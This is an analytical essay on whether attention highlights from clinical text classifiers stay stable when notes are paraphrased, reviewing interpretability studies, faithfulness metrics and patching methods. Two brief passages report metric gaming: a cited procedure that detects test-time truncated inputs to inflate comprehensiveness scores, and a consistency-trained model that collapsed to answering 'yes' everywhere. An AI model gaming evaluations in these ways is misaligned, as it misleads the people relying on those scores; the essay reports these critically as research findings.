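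For diagnosis coding, overlap with expert annotations is even lower. Li and colleagues had experts mark the passages that support each ICD code in 150 hospital discharge summaries, and tested three coding models that use attention. For each code, they took the 200 tokens with the most attention. On 64 of the summaries, token F1 was between 3.1% and 5.0% when positions had to match and between 6.5% and 8.8% when they didn't. Span-matching F1 stayed below 1%. Passages chosen by the language model Gemini 2-Flash scored 30.1% and 37.3% on the same two token measures.

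Much of this gap comes from the number of tokens highlighted. PLM-ICD, the coding model built on a pretrained transformer, highlighted 173,633 tokens, while the annotators marked 12,517, so its F1 would have been only 13% even if it had found every token they marked. Its recall was 32%, against 52% for Gemini, a much smaller difference than between their F1 scores of 4.3% and 30.1%. In a related test with only the 50 most common codes, cutting the selection from 200 tokens to 50 raised PLM-ICD's position-independent F1 from 5.6% to 12.2%, while its recall fell from 60% to 44%. The attention rationales are still poor, since most of what they highlight is irrelevant to a human coder, but F1 alone makes them look worse than they are.

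Human annotators don't agree perfectly either. When a second annotator marked some of the codes in 13 summaries, the token F1 between the two annotators was 53% and the span F1 was 32%. The second annotator marked about 80% of the tokens that the main annotator had marked, but the main annotator had marked only 44% of the second annotator's tokens, so the second annotator marked a good deal more. A model with a token F1 of 50% against one of these annotators would agree with that annotator about as well as the other annotator did.

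Li and colleagues also trained models on passages that Gemini had selected. Penalizing attention outside those passages raised PLM-ICD's token F1 only from 12.2% to 13.2% and barely changed coding accuracy. A model trained to label the passages directly, as in named-entity recognition, scored a much higher F1 on position-independent spans than PLM-ICD (30.6% against 4.3%), but a lower coding F1, averaged over codes (53.5% against 61.1%). Neither experiment included paraphrases, so it remains open whether a model trained to match human highlights would still select the same passages when the wording changes.

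### What an overlap report should contain

A reader can interpret an overlap score if the report gives:

- the attribution method and its settings, including layers, heads or baseline, how it combines word pieces, and whether it drops special tokens or stopwords
- the value of $k$, the lengths of the texts, and whether the score covers the whole note or only the reworded sentence
- the number of pairs that the classifier got right both times, wrong both times, and flipped, with separate overlap scores for each group
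- raw and concept-aligned Jaccard overlap, each with its chance level, and the ceiling for the raw score
- the matching table, with the error rate that a clinician found in a sample of it
- cue retention, with the number of pairs behind it and the rule for cues of several words
- the spread of scores as well as the mean, because an average of 0.5 can come from uniformly middling pairs or from an even mix of perfect matches and complete misses
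- any overlap with human highlights on a separate line, next to the agreement between the annotators

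## What paraphrase experiments have found

No published experiment appears to have measured how word-level attention changes when clinicians reword their notes in ordinary ways. *DARE* comes closest. It scored attention on hospital discharge summaries, but its attack searched for the most damaging synonyms. Other studies have tried milder rewording, but on general text and with other ways of scoring words. The medical experiments mostly track a model's answers, its written reasoning or its attention to an X-ray. These experiments give some idea of what to expect from the chest-pain pair, though less than their headline figures suggest.

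### How often the top word changes

In *Robust Explanations for User Trust in Enterprise NLP Systems*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) compared word-level explanations before and after altering the text in 64,800 cases. They gave six classifiers 200 texts from each of three datasets (film-review snippets, news items and full film reviews) and altered each text in 18 ways. Two of the classifiers, BERT and RoBERTa, were encoders, in which every token can draw on the whole text. The other four were decoders from the Qwen and Llama families, with 7 to 70 billion parameters.

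To score a word, they deleted it and ran the classifier again:

$$\text{Imp}(w_i)=P(\hat{y}\mid x)-P(\hat{y}\mid x_{-i})$$

Here $\hat{y}$ is the model's label for the full text, and $x_{-i}$ is the text without word $i$. If the chest-pain classifier gave "absent" a probability of 0.97 for "Patient denies chest pain" and 0.10 for "Patient chest pain", "denies" would score 0.87. This leave-one-out method uses only the classifier's output, not attention or gradients. The top-word flip rate is the share of cases in which the highest-scoring word changes.

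| Change to the text | Encoders | Decoders |
|---|---|---|
| Deleting words | 0.834 | 0.198 |
| Shuffling nearby words | 0.692 | 0.221 |
| Synonyms, or translation into German and back | 0.027–0.030 | 0.021–0.022 |
| All changes, including typing errors | 0.470 | 0.125 |

Zhang and colleagues' main result is that decoders have a 73% lower flip rate than encoders, but nearly all of that gap comes from damaged text. With synonyms and back-translation, the only changes tested that resemble a clinical paraphrase, the top word changed in about 3 cases in 100 for encoders and 2 in 100 for decoders. If all six kinds of change count equally towards the average, swapped and missing letters changed the encoders' top word in about 62 cases in 100. At the strongest setting, though, a fifth of the letters change, far more than a clinician would mistype.

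The low paraphrase figures need some caution, because the printed formula compares the positions of the top words instead of the words themselves. Deleting an early word shifts every later word by one place, so an unchanged top word can count as a flip. In the chest-pain pair, the formula would wrongly count a change from "denies" to "patient" as stable, because each is the second word of its sentence, and would wrongly count a change from "denies" to "no" as a flip. A synonym swap leaves every word in its place, so the flip rate stays low even when the top word itself has changed.

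Back-translation usually moves words, so its low rate is harder to explain. Perhaps the translation program returned many texts almost unchanged, but Zhang and colleagues don't report how much it altered them. The synonym test also leaves some short texts unchanged, because it rounds down the number of words to replace. "Patient denies chest pain" would stay the same at the 20% setting, as would any text under 20 words at 5%.

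Changes in the predicted label don't explain the encoders' instability. BERT's flip rate was still 0.471 among cases where its label stayed the same. RoBERTa kept its label in 100.0% of cases, which is surprising because up to a fifth of the words in the reviews were missing. A classifier that gave every text the same label would also achieve this, and the paper reports no accuracy figures that would rule it out. The comparison between encoders and decoders also confounds design with size, as Zhang and colleagues acknowledge. The smallest decoder has 56 times as many parameters as the larger encoder.

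### A stability score that doesn't compare paraphrases

*Empirical Characterization of Rationale Stability Under Controlled Perturbations for Explainable Pattern Recognition* computes the cosine similarity between the SHAP values of different texts that share a label, then averages over the pairs. For BERT, this score fell from 0.1097 on the original texts to 0.0945 on the reworded ones. The drop does not directly measure how much paraphrasing changes a rationale, because the score never compares a text with its own paraphrase.

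| Model | SST-2, original | SST-2, reworded | IMDB, original | IMDB, reworded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa | 0.1995 | 0.1792 | 0.1893 | 0.1698 |
| BERT | 0.1097 | 0.0945 | 0.1493 | 0.1342 |
| DistilBERT | 0.0061 | 0.0047 | 0.0117 | 0.0099 |

These results are from the test sets. SST-2 and IMDB contain film reviews. Low values are to be expected because two reviewers can praise different films for unrelated reasons.

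The score can miss a complete shift in the rationales. Suppose a classifier puts all its weight on "denies" in both "Patient denies chest pain" and "Patient denies nausea". If a program aligns the weights word by word, the similarity is 1. If the paraphrases are "The patient has no chest pain" and "The patient has no nausea", and all the weight moves to "patient", the similarity is still 1, although both rationales have lost the negation. The score can also fall when no rationale has moved, because replacing "film" with "movie" in one review and with "picture" in another leaves the two texts with fewer words in common.

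A program reworded the text mildly, replacing words with WordNet synonyms at a probability of 20%. The drop in score for BERT on SST-2 was statistically significant in a test on 200 samples (p = 0.021), but the score can't separate a change in rationales from a change in shared vocabulary. DistilBERT's explanations were proportionally the least robust in the table, with their score falling 23% on SST-2, compared with 14% for BERT and 10% for RoBERTa, although the paper concludes that they were more robust to rewording.

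### Choosing the passage and choosing the words

Highlighting the right word in a long note requires first finding the right sentence. Subramanian, Islam and Khan (2026) tested these two steps separately in *Beyond Unsafe Detection*, though on chatbot conversations. They trained a model to mark which of a user's messages, and which words within them, had led a chatbot to give an unsafe answer. They then paraphrased every user message, left the chatbot's replies and the evidence labels unchanged, and ran the model again.

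The F1 for choosing messages fell from 61.9 to 46.9 (95% interval for the drop, 8.9 to 21.5 points). The F1 for choosing words fell only from 91.4 to 88.0, and the interval for that drop reached zero. Subramanian and colleagues infer that paraphrasing disturbs the choice of message more than the choice of words within it.

The first half of that inference is well supported, but the second is weaker because most of the scored text counted as evidence. In a related comparison on 99 of the conversations, 82.4% of the scored characters counted as evidence, so a program that marked every character there would have an F1 of about 90. A word-level score near 90 therefore does little to show that the model was picking out particular words in either version.

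The rank correlation between message scores before and after paraphrasing measures stability more directly than F1, and it was only 0.419. If a clinical classifier behaved similarly, rewording the text could move the highlight to a different sentence. However, the model in this experiment was trained specifically to mark evidence, while attention weights are not.

### When rewording changes the answer

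The largest medical test of rewording, *PSF-Med* (Sadanandan and Behzadan, 2026), measures whether models' answers change. It contains 26,850 questions about chest X-rays from the United States, Spain and Vietnam, along with 92,856 paraphrases written by GPT-4 and kept after filtering. Vision-language models answered each version about the same image. The share of paraphrases that reversed the yes-or-no answer ranged from 3.3% for a fine-tuned version of Google's MedGemma-4B to 36.8% for RadFM, both on the American images.

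Readers will find other flip rates for the same models in the paper. MedGemma-4B has a rate of 6.7% in the main results for the American images and 15.6% in an appendix. Much of the difference probably comes from counting per paraphrase in one place and per question in the other, since a question counts as flipped if any of its paraphrases reverses the answer. With 2.7 paraphrases per question and independent flips, 6.7% per paraphrase would give about 17% per question:

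$$1-(1-0.067)^{2.7}\approx 0.17$$

On the Spanish images, the same calculation converts 13.1% to 43%, close to the 42.4% in the appendix. For the larger MedGemma-27B, however, the appendix figure (8.1%) is lower than the main one (10.6%), which is very unlikely if both cover the same set of questions.

In one breakdown, 39.4% of negation-related paraphrases reversed the answer, compared with 7% to 10% for synonyms, changes of sentence structure and other rewordings. This is consistent with the concern that a model may process "no" and "denies" differently, although some of the negation-related paraphrases may have changed the meaning.

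A model may rarely flip its answer when a question is paraphrased and still make poor use of the image. When Sadanandan and Behzadan replaced the X-ray with a blank image, MedGemma-27B kept its answer to 85.0% of questions about whether a finding was present, and MedGemma-4B kept its answer to 66.4%. The larger model flipped less often under paraphrase (9.4% against 18.2%), but this may be partly because it guessed from the question. The researchers describe a trade-off between consistency and use of the image. The third model, CheXagent, doesn't fit this trade-off well, because it flipped more often than MedGemma-4B and also kept its answer without the image more often.

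A text classifier that had learned to treat "patient" as a sign of absence would be consistent in the same unhelpful way.

### Attention to the X-ray

Part of *PSF-Med* concerns attention, but only attention to regions of an image. Radiologists had drawn boxes around the findings in the Spanish X-rays. For 200 of these images, Sadanandan and Behzadan averaged MedGemma's attention over heads and over layers 10 to 20, then measured its overlap with the boxes. The overlap was 8.4% for questions where the answer flipped, 41% lower than the 14.2% for questions where it didn't.

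They interpret this as a sign that flips are associated with a failure to attend to the relevant evidence. The result doesn't show that rewording moved the attention, because it compares one group of questions with another, and the questions that flipped may have been about less visible findings. Testing this would require comparing attention on the same question before and after rewording.

The paper also defines its measure in two ways. In the main text it is the share of attention weight that falls inside the box, while in the appendix it is the share of the box that the most-attended tenth of the image covers. Under the appendix definition, a random tenth of the image would cover 10% of a box on average, so 14.2% would be only slightly better than chance and 8.4% slightly worse. The model's attention would then be a poor guide to where the finding is in both groups.

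These results can't be extended to highlighted words, because the tokens studied represent patches of an X-ray, while the paraphrasing changed the wording of the question. A vision-language model could keep its attention on the same patch while its attention to the words "evidence" or "show" changed completely.

### An internal feature that varies with phrasing

Sadanandan and Behzadan used a sparse autoencoder to find out what changes inside the model when paraphrasing a question flips its answer. A sparse autoencoder is a network that represents a layer's vector as a combination of many possible features, only a few of which are active at once. The researchers applied one with 16,384 features to layer 17 of MedGemma-4B and studied 158 flips. Feature 3818 often changed greatly between a question and its paraphrase. In one case it rose from 0 for "Is there pleural effusion?" to 268 for "Is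 pleural fluid present?", and the answer went from yes to no.

They tested whether the feature caused the flips by removing its change from the paraphrase's vector:

$$x_{\text{patched}}=x_{\text{para}}-\Delta f\,w$$

where $\Delta f$ is the difference in the feature's activity between the two wordings and $w$ is the direction it adds to the vector. On average, this moved the gap between the "yes" and "no" scores 44.8% of the way back to its original value. It fully reversed 23 of the 158 flips. The same procedure on 158 questions without a flip changed the gap by almost nothing. So the feature does influence the answer, but in most cases other parts of the model contributed enough to sustain the flip.

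Setting the feature to zero for every question reduced the flip rate from 15.6% to 10.8% and accuracy from 78.2% to 76.9%. A much simpler remedy, rewriting every question into one fixed form ("Is [finding] present in this chest radiograph?"), reduced the flip rate to 12.4% with almost no loss of accuracy. Developers could similarly convert "denies X" and "has no X" in clinical notes into a single phrase before classification. The highlights would then necessarily match, but they would fall on the program's words instead of the doctor's.

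The feature's meaning is less certain. *PSF-Med* describes it as a response to formal rather than casual phrasing, with activity of 0 to 50 for questions of the form "Does this show X?". A companion paper, *Mechanistically Guided LoRA Improves Paraphrase Consistency in Medical Vision-Language Models* (Sadanandan and Behzadan, 2026), reports activity of 296 for "Does this show pneumothorax?" and concludes that the feature distinguishes asking about presence from asking about exclusion, which would make it closely related to negation. The pleural effusion example doesn't fit this account either, because both of its questions ask about presence. The patching result doesn't depend on how the feature is interpreted.

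### Training for consistency alone

The companion paper also tests whether training can make the answers consistent. Sadanandan and Behzadan added small trainable matrices, called LoRA adapters, to layers 15 to 19 of MedGemma-4B, which amounted to about 0.1% of the model's parameters. They first trained the adapters only to give a question and its paraphrase the same probabilities. The penalty was the symmetric Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far apart two probability distributions are:

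$$L_{\text{cons}}=\tfrac12\big[D_{KL}(p\,\|\,p')+D_{KL}(p'\,\|\,p)\big]$$

Here $p$ and $p'$ are the model's yes-or-no probabilities for the two wordings. If the probability of "yes" is 0.9 for one wording and 0.6 for the other, the penalty is about 0.27. If it is 0.99 for both, the penalty is zero, whether or not "yes" is right. The model reduced the penalty this way, by answering "yes" to every question, and its accuracy fell to chance.

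Adding a second term that penalises wrong answers prevented the collapse:

$$L=L_{\text{cons}}-\log p(y)-\log p'(y)$$

where $y$ is the correct answer. If the correct answer is "no" and both wordings give it a probability of 0.01, the new terms add about 9.2, so answering "yes" to everything becomes very costly. After training on 500 pairs with this combined penalty, the flip rate on 158 American test questions fell from 14.6% to 4.4%, and accuracy changed from 84.2% to 82.3%, which is within the range of chance. On 250 Spanish questions, which the training had not used, flips fell from 13.6% to 7.8%.

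Layers 15 to 19 were chosen for the adapters on the basis of Feature 3818, but training layers 0 to 10 worked better, reducing the difference in the yes–no gap between paraphrases by 86% rather than 80%. The best place for a remedy can evidently differ from the place where the change occurs in the network.

Sadanandan and Behzadan didn't measure highlights before or after training, so it is unknown whether more consistent answers bring more consistent rationales. The collapse is still a warning for methods such as FAR, which train directly for stable highlights. Even with an accuracy term, a model could take a similar shortcut by keeping its highlight on "patient" while still using "denies" and "no" to get the label right.

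### Changes in the reasons a model writes

In *MEDEQUALQA*, Ghosh, Gupta and colleagues (2025) changed only the patient's pronouns to study abstractive rationales, which a model writes as new text. Physicians marked the symptoms and conditions that determined the answer to each of 2,000 medical questions. Each question appeared in its original form, with "he" and "she" swapped, and with "they". Further versions each left out one of the marked symptoms or conditions, for a total of about 23,000 items per pronoun setting.

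GPT-4.1 wrote out its reasoning for each item. Ghosh and colleagues converted the answers to sentence embeddings and compared them across pronouns. The average cosine similarity was 0.84 to 0.86 in their table (0.82 in the text), and the 5th percentile was roughly 0.73 to 0.75. For each comparison, they read 200 pairs from near the 5th percentile and sorted the differences into four types.

The type called a factor shift most resembles a highlight moving from one word to another. The model reaches a diagnosis in both versions but attributes it to a different symptom or condition. Factor shifts occurred most often when a case contained conflicting evidence. The remaining types were changes in the order of the reasoning, the steps of care included, and the tone.

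Embedding similarity can miss factor shifts, because two explanations that agree on everything except the decisive symptom can have very similar embeddings. Such shifts may also occur among the high-scoring pairs that nobody read. The table doesn't compare two runs on identical wording, so it is unclear how much of the variation comes from the pronouns and how much from the model's usual variability. Even a clear factor shift in the written explanations wouldn't show that attention inside the model had moved, because a written explanation is a separate output.

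### Whether the paraphrases kept their meaning

Some of the synonym attacks changed the meaning of a text, and the milder rewordings in these experiments can too. Exchanging "he" and "she" keeps the symptom words but can change their medical significance. Ghosh and colleagues list hirsutism and a history of breast cancer among the conditions associated with factor shifts. Hirsutism is male-pattern hair growth in a woman, so the same description may no longer be abnormal after the exchange, and a different emphasis would then be correct.

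*PSF-Med* has the most careful check. GPT-5-mini judged every pair by a strict rule: the two questions must have the same answer for every possible chest X-ray. A second model, Claude Haiku 4.5, agreed on 458 of 500 pairs. That is a good rate of agreement, but the disputed 8.4% is larger than MedGemma-4B's flip rate of 6.7% per paraphrase. If a share $e$ of the pairs really differ in meaning, and a careful model changes its answer on all of them, then

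$$\text{observed flip rate}=e+(1-e)f$$

where $f$ is the flip rate on the valid pairs. With an invented $e$ of 4%, an observed rate of 6.7% would leave only 2.8% as real inconsistency. Errors of this size matter little for RadFM, at 36.8%, but they could change the ranking of the better models.

Some of the published examples look doubtful. One equates "pneumothorax" with "a collapsed lung", and another equates "atelectasis" with "lung collapse". Pneumothorax is air between the lung and the chest wall, and atelectasis is a loss of air within the lung. They are different diagnoses, so a model could reasonably answer yes to one and no to the other.

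The negation pairs are the most relevant to "denies" and "no", but also the hardest to trust. Sadanandan and Behzadan report that the judge rejected 93.3% of them, yet they list 16,714 as remaining after filtering. Both figures can be right only if GPT-4 wrote about 250,000 negation paraphrases, but at six paraphrases per question it could have written only about 161,000 of all kinds. Some of the 39.4% flip rate may therefore come from questions such as "Can X be ruled out?", where the opposite answer is correct. Sadanandan and Behzadan state that formal human review would strengthen the validation.

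Experiments on highlights need a stricter test of paraphrase than experiments on answers. "Patient denies chest pain" and "Patient has had no symptoms since admission" would probably both get the label "absent", but the second sentence doesn't mention chest pain, so its rationale has to consist of other words. Two clinicians could check such pairs by labelling each sentence without seeing its partner and underlining the words that support the label. A pair would qualify only if the labels agree and the underlined words express the same finding and the same negation. With about 385 qualifying pairs, researchers could estimate to within five percentage points how often a classifier's highlight loses the negation cue.

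## Testing whether the highlighted words mattered to the model

When a paraphrase moves the highlight from "denies" to "patient", an overlap score shows that the highlight moved but not why. The classifier may have reached "absent" in a different way, or it may have worked as before and only the highlight changed. The easiest first check is whether the prediction changed. Combining that with whether the rationale changed gives the four cases in the table, which treats "denies" and "no" as the same concept.

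| | Rationale keeps the same concepts | Rationale moves to other concepts |
|---|---|---|
| **Prediction stays the same** | The display is consistent for this pair. It may still miss what the model uses. | Either the model used different evidence for the same answer, or only the display moved. |
| **Prediction changes** | The location of the highlight doesn't explain the change. The model may have highlighted "no" without treating it as a negation. | The shift and the error may be connected, but one need not have caused the other. |

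The chest-pain pair belongs in the top right cell. In the bottom right cell, a weak internal representation of "no" could cause both the wrong answer and the shift in attention, in which case forcing attention back onto "no" would not correct the answer. The most overconfident reading of the table would be that the model got these answers wrong because it "looked at" the wrong word.

A very bad display can produce the result in the top left cell, even though it looks like the best one. A program that colours "patient" in every sentence, without using the classifier, gets a Jaccard overlap of 1 on every paraphrase pair that contains the word. It also colours "patient" in "Patient reports chest pain", where the correct label is the opposite. A stability test therefore needs a companion test on pairs that differ only in the negation. A display that marks the words responsible for the answer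 should change between "denies" and "reports", or at least change the sign of its scores, while the program that always colours "patient" still gets an overlap of 1.

### The dispute over attention as explanation

Jain and Wallace (2019), in *Attention is not Explanation*, asked whether attention weights help explain why a model made its prediction. Their main classifiers used a BiLSTM, a network that reads a text in both directions and produces one vector per word. A single attention layer then averaged those vectors. The tasks included classifying sentiment and news topics, and using intensive-care discharge summaries to determine whether a patient had diabetes and whether a patient's anemia was acute or chronic.

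Jain and Wallace argued that if attention explains predictions, it should agree with other measures of a word's importance. They compared attention with gradients using Kendall's tau, a rank correlation. For a BiLSTM, the average correlation was between 0.08 and 0.47 across the classification tasks. For a simpler network that processes each word separately before averaging, it was between 0.65 and 0.81. They suspect the BiLSTM's correlations are lower because its word vectors mix in information from surrounding words.

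They also argued that different attention weights should lead to different predictions. Keeping the word vectors fixed, they shuffled each text's weights 100 times. They then searched for weights that differed as much as possible from the originals while changing the output by no more than 0.01. In one negative film review, the search moved the attention from "waste" to "was" and the output stayed at 0.01. For many texts in every dataset, they found very different weights that gave practically the same output.

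The chest-pain sentence shows how this can happen. Suppose the BiLSTM has spread the negation across the sentence, so that the vectors at "patient", "denies", "chest" and "pain" carry 3.5, 4.0, 3.0 and 3.0 units of evidence for "absent" (these values are invented). Attention weights of 0.15, 0.45, 0.22 and 0.18 give a weighted average of 3.525, which the last step turns into a probability of 0.971. Putting all the weight on "patient" gives 3.5, and the probability is still 0.971.

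Diabetes was an exception. When the model predicted that a patient had the disease, shuffling the attention weights changed the output considerably, probably because a few words indicate diabetes very reliably. For notes without diabetes, changing the weights had little effect. "Patient denies chest pain" also has a negative label, but the word "denies" determines it, so we can't infer from this result whether shuffling the weights would change the output for that sentence.

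Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, objected that no trained model had produced the alternative weights. Jain and Wallace had set them from outside the model, separately for each text, whereas a model normally computes its attention weights with parameters it learned along with all its others. Wiegreffe and Pinter also argued that a second possible explanation doesn't make the first one false.

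Their reply includes several tests. In one, they fixed the attention at equal weights for all words and retrained the model. This lowered F1 by less than 0.01 on two news datasets, so attention contributed too little on those tasks to be worth debating. In another, they took the attention weights from a trained BiLSTM and imposed them on a simple network that sees each word in isolation. If the weights were arbitrary, they shouldn't improve the simple network's performance.

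| Model and attention weights (F1) | Diabetes | Anemia | SST | IMDb |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BiLSTM, learned weights | 0.775 | 0.938 | 0.831 | 0.902 |
| BiLSTM, equal weights | 0.706 | 0.899 | 0.822 | 0.879 |
| Simple network, equal weights | 0.404 | 0.873 | 0.812 | 0.863 |
| Simple network, its own learned weights | 0.699 | 0.920 | 0.817 | 0.888 |
| Simple network, weights from the BiLSTM | **0.753** | 0.931 | **0.824** | **0.905** |
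| Simple network, weights from an adversary | 0.503 | **0.932** | 0.592 | 0.700 |

The simple network performed better with the BiLSTM's weights than with weights it learned itself, so the BiLSTM's weights evidently mark words that are useful for the task. This doesn't show that the BiLSTM relied on those words, because any good list of relevant words would help the simple network.

The adversary in the last row is a whole model, which Wiegreffe and Pinter trained to copy the original's predictions while attending elsewhere. It minimises

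$$\text{TVD}(\hat{y}_a,\hat{y}_b)-\lambda\,\text{KL}(\alpha_a\,\|\,\alpha_b)$$

where TVD is the distance between the two models' predictions, KL is the divergence between their attention weights, and $\lambda$ sets how much the second term counts. Such models exist. One matched the original's F1 of 0.775 on diabetes, with predictions that differed by 0.015 on average and clearly different attention. (The diabetes adversary in the table used a larger $\lambda$, and its own F1 had already dropped to 0.690, so that comparison is a little unfair to it.) Wiegreffe and Pinter accept that this should give pause to anyone who wants the one faithful account of a prediction from attention, but they think attention can still provide a plausible one.

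Their random-seed test is the part of their argument most relevant to paraphrasing. They trained the same model eight times from different random starting points and compared the attention. On notes without diabetes, the attention weights varied considerably between runs. To attribute a shift in attention to a paraphrase, we first need to know how much the highlights change when the model is retrained and the text stays the same.

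### The same question on clinical notes

Jain, Mohammadi and Wallace (2019) repeated the original experiments on hospital records in *An Analysis of Attention over Clinical Notes for Predictive Tasks*. Three tasks used intensive-care notes to predict readmission within 30 days, death within a year, and 25 types of acute condition. Two others used the records of 7,174 patients who had hip or knee surgery. For the BiLSTM, the average correlation between attention and gradients ranged from 0.24 to 0.49. In a significant majority of cases, changing the attention weights did not change the prediction.

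In a new test, they first trained a logistic regression, which gives each word one fixed coefficient and ignores word order. They then replaced the BiLSTM's attention weights with weights computed from the sizes of those coefficients. The table gives the area under the ROC curve, which is the chance that a model ranks a random positive case above a random negative one.

| Task | Logistic regression | BiLSTM without attention | BiLSTM with attention | Weights replaced at test time |
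|---|---|---|---|---|
| Readmission | 0.70 | 0.63 | 0.71 | 0.69 |
| Death within a year | 0.82 | 0.74 | 0.83 | 0.80 |
| Knee surgery complications | 0.80 | 0.66 | 0.79 | 0.81 |
| Hip surgery complications | 0.76 | 0.63 | 0.75 | 0.74 |
| Acute conditions | 0.86 | 0.78 | 0.86 | 0.81 |

Attention clearly improves the BiLSTM, but on most tasks its attention weights can be replaced with another model's with little loss in performance. The replacement weights would also produce very stable highlights, because each word has the same coefficient in every note. A model can therefore predict well and have stable highlights even when the highlights come from a different model.

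These notes averaged between about 2,600 and 3,900 tokens, so they allow far more alternative attention weights than a four-word sentence does. The networks were also older than BERT and had only one attention layer. In a transformer, the question applies to each layer and head, and I doubt the answer is the same for all of them.

Research from 2025 and 2026 has mostly moved to narrower questions. Fesser and colleagues distinguish attention that adds almost nothing from attention that spreads information, and Sadanandan and Behzadan alter a model's internal vectors to see which affect its answer. Other researchers compare attention with alternative methods by removing the highlighted words, which requires a way to score the result.

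### Removing the rationale, or keeping nothing else

The benchmark *ERASER* (2019) introduced two scores for this purpose. If $x$ is the text, $r$ the rationale, $x\setminus r$ the text without the rationale, and $\hat{y}$ the label predicted for the full text, then

$$\text{comprehensiveness}=P(\hat{y}\mid x)-P(\hat{y}\mid x\setminus r)$$

$$\text{sufficiency}=P(\hat{y}\mid x)-P(\hat{y}\mid r)$$

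Comprehensiveness is the drop in the model's confidence when the rationale is removed from the input, and sufficiency is the drop when the input contains only the rationale. *Benchmarking Faithfulness* (2023) explains that a faithful rationale should have high comprehensiveness and low sufficiency.

Both scores work poorly for negated findings. For example, a chest-pain classifier might give "absent" a probability of 0.05 when the text asserts chest pain and 0.97 otherwise, even when the text doesn't mention chest pain.

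| Rationale | Comprehensiveness | Sufficiency |
|---|---|---|
| denies | 0.92 | 0 |
| denies, chest, pain | 0 | 0 |
| chest, pain | 0 | 0.92 |
| patient | 0 | 0 |

The rationale a clinician would choose, "denies chest pain", gets the same scores as "patient". Removing it leaves only "Patient", and the classifier still predicts "absent" because no remaining text asserts the finding. Adding a third label, "not mentioned", would solve this. The probability of "absent" would then fall when "denies chest pain" is removed, and would also be low for "patient" alone.

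A more general objection is that deleting words produces unnatural text. Most doctors wouldn't write "Patient chest pain", and a classifier may respond to the odd phrasing as well as to the missing verb. *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations* (2021) makes the same point about replacing words with a mask token that the classifier did not see in training. The resulting score partly reflects how the model handles unfamiliar input. Training the classifier on masked texts makes them familiar, but also produces a different model from the one that needed explaining.

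Unfamiliar input also makes the scores easy to manipulate. *Goodhart's Law Applies to NLP's Explanation Benchmarks* (2023) adds a procedure that detects when a text has been cut down for the test and changes the model's output only then. On one medical dataset, this raised the comprehensiveness of attention rationales from 0.13 to 0.61 and that of randomly chosen words from 0.05 to 0.65, while F1 stayed at 58.2. An honest developer wouldn't do this, but it shows that a high score doesn't guarantee a good rationale.

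### Attention, gradients and relevance propagation on care records

In *Explaining care need assessment surveys*, Şerbetci, Blüher and colleagues (2025) worked with 72,680 German applications for long-term care benefits. They fine-tuned a German medical BERT to predict the assessed level of need from the assessors' notes. They then tested each explanation method by removing tokens one at a time, starting with the highest-scoring, and tracking the fall in F1. If a method finds the words the model depends on, F1 should drop steeply early on.

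Their comparison covered attention, gradient times activation (a relative of gradient times input), integrated gradients, layer-wise relevance propagation and random scores. Layer-wise relevance propagation passes the output score backwards through the network, dividing it at each layer according to how much each unit contributed, so that the total stays the same. This method did best by a wide margin, and integrated gradients came a distant second, ahead of attention. Once every token was removed, F1 was about 0.35 for all methods, which the model reaches from the length of the text alone.

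Attention was also at a disadvantage here because it produces one map per text, which has to serve for every label. A display for the chest-pain classifier has the same limitation, since an attention weight on "patient" doesn't show whether the word counted for or against "absent".

The ranking changed when a person judged the results. Şerbetci and colleagues combined the scores into lists of top phrases for each area of daily life, and one of them checked whether each phrase belonged there. The checker accepted 87% of the phrases from integrated gradients and 86% of those from relevance propagation. The removal test measures the effect on the model, while the phrase check is closer to a measure of plausibility, so the two rankings can differ without conflicting, although the team treats the difference as a discrepancy.

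The study didn't include paraphrases, but its removal test suits them well because a developer can run it on both the original and the paraphrased text. If removing the highlighted word "patient" lowers the probability of "absent" no more than removing a random word does, "patient" probably didn't affect the model's prediction much.

### Rewriting the sentence pair

Replacing words avoids some of the problems of deleting them, because the new sentence can be one that a doctor might write. For the paraphrase, three replacements are particularly useful:

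- "The patient" becomes "She", which removes the highlighted word.
- "No" becomes "some", which removes the negation and should change the answer to "present".
- "Has no" becomes "denies", which restores the original cue.

The table gives invented probabilities of "absent" for three classifiers. All three label both "The patient denies chest pain" and "The patient has no chest pain" as "absent", and all three could highlight "patient" in the second sentence.

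| Sentence | Classifier A | Classifier B | Classifier C |
|---|---|---|---|
| The patient has no chest pain | 0.96 | 0.90 | 0.93 |
| The patient has some chest pain | 0.04 | 0.86 | 0.91 |
| She has no chest pain | 0.95 | 0.35 | 0.92 |
| She has some chest pain | 0.05 | 0.30 | 0.90 |
| The patient denies chest pain | 0.97 | 0.98 | 0.98 |
| The patient reports chest pain | 0.03 | 0.20 | 0.06 |

Classifier A uses the negation. Its answer reverses when "no" becomes "some" and hardly changes when "she" replaces "the patient". The highlight on "patient" must therefore come from contextual mixing, an attention sink, or another feature of the attention, such as a head that follows position.

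Classifier B has learned a shortcut. Changing "the patient" to "she" lowers the probability of "absent" by more than 0.5, while changing "no" to "some" lowers it by only 0.04, so the highlight on "patient" is accurate. The last two rows show that B does respond to "denies" and "reports", so a test that used only those verbs would have missed most of the problem.

Classifier C also doesn't use "no", but "patient" isn't the cause. It leans towards "absent" in every sentence with "has", whatever the subject. It therefore gets the paraphrase right by luck, and highlighting any word in the paraphrase wouldn't properly explain the answer.

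Each replacement changes more than one thing. Using "She" removes the article and moves the later words forward, so "The woman has no chest pain" is a useful check. "Some" might have its own associations, so "mild" or "severe" could replace it. The pattern should also hold for many findings, since a model can respond differently to "chest pain" and "nausea".

### Exchanging vectors inside the model

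Activation patching can distinguish mixing from a sink. It copies an internal vector from one run of the model into another and measures how much the answer changes. Rewriting the text can't distinguish the two, because in both cases the classifier uses the negation and doesn't need the word "patient".

"The patient has no chest pain" and "The patient has some chest pain" suit this well because they have the same number of words, so every position has a counterpart. The developer runs classifier A on both and stores the vectors that enter the last layer. Then the "no" sentence runs again, with the vector at "patient" taken from the "some" sentence. If $s$ is the score for "present" minus the score for "absent", the effect is

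$$E=\frac{s_{\text{patched}}-s_{\text{no}}}{s_{\text{some}}-s_{\text{no}}}$$

An effect of 0 means the exchange made no difference, and an effect of 1 means it moved the score all the way to that of the "some" sentence. With invented scores of −3.2 for "no" and 3.2 for "some", a patched score of −0.6 gives an effect of about 0.41. This would mean that the vector at "patient" contains information about the negation, through contextual mixing, and that the classifier uses it. Highlighting "patient" would then correctly identify a vector the classifier uses, but would mislead readers about which word the information came from.

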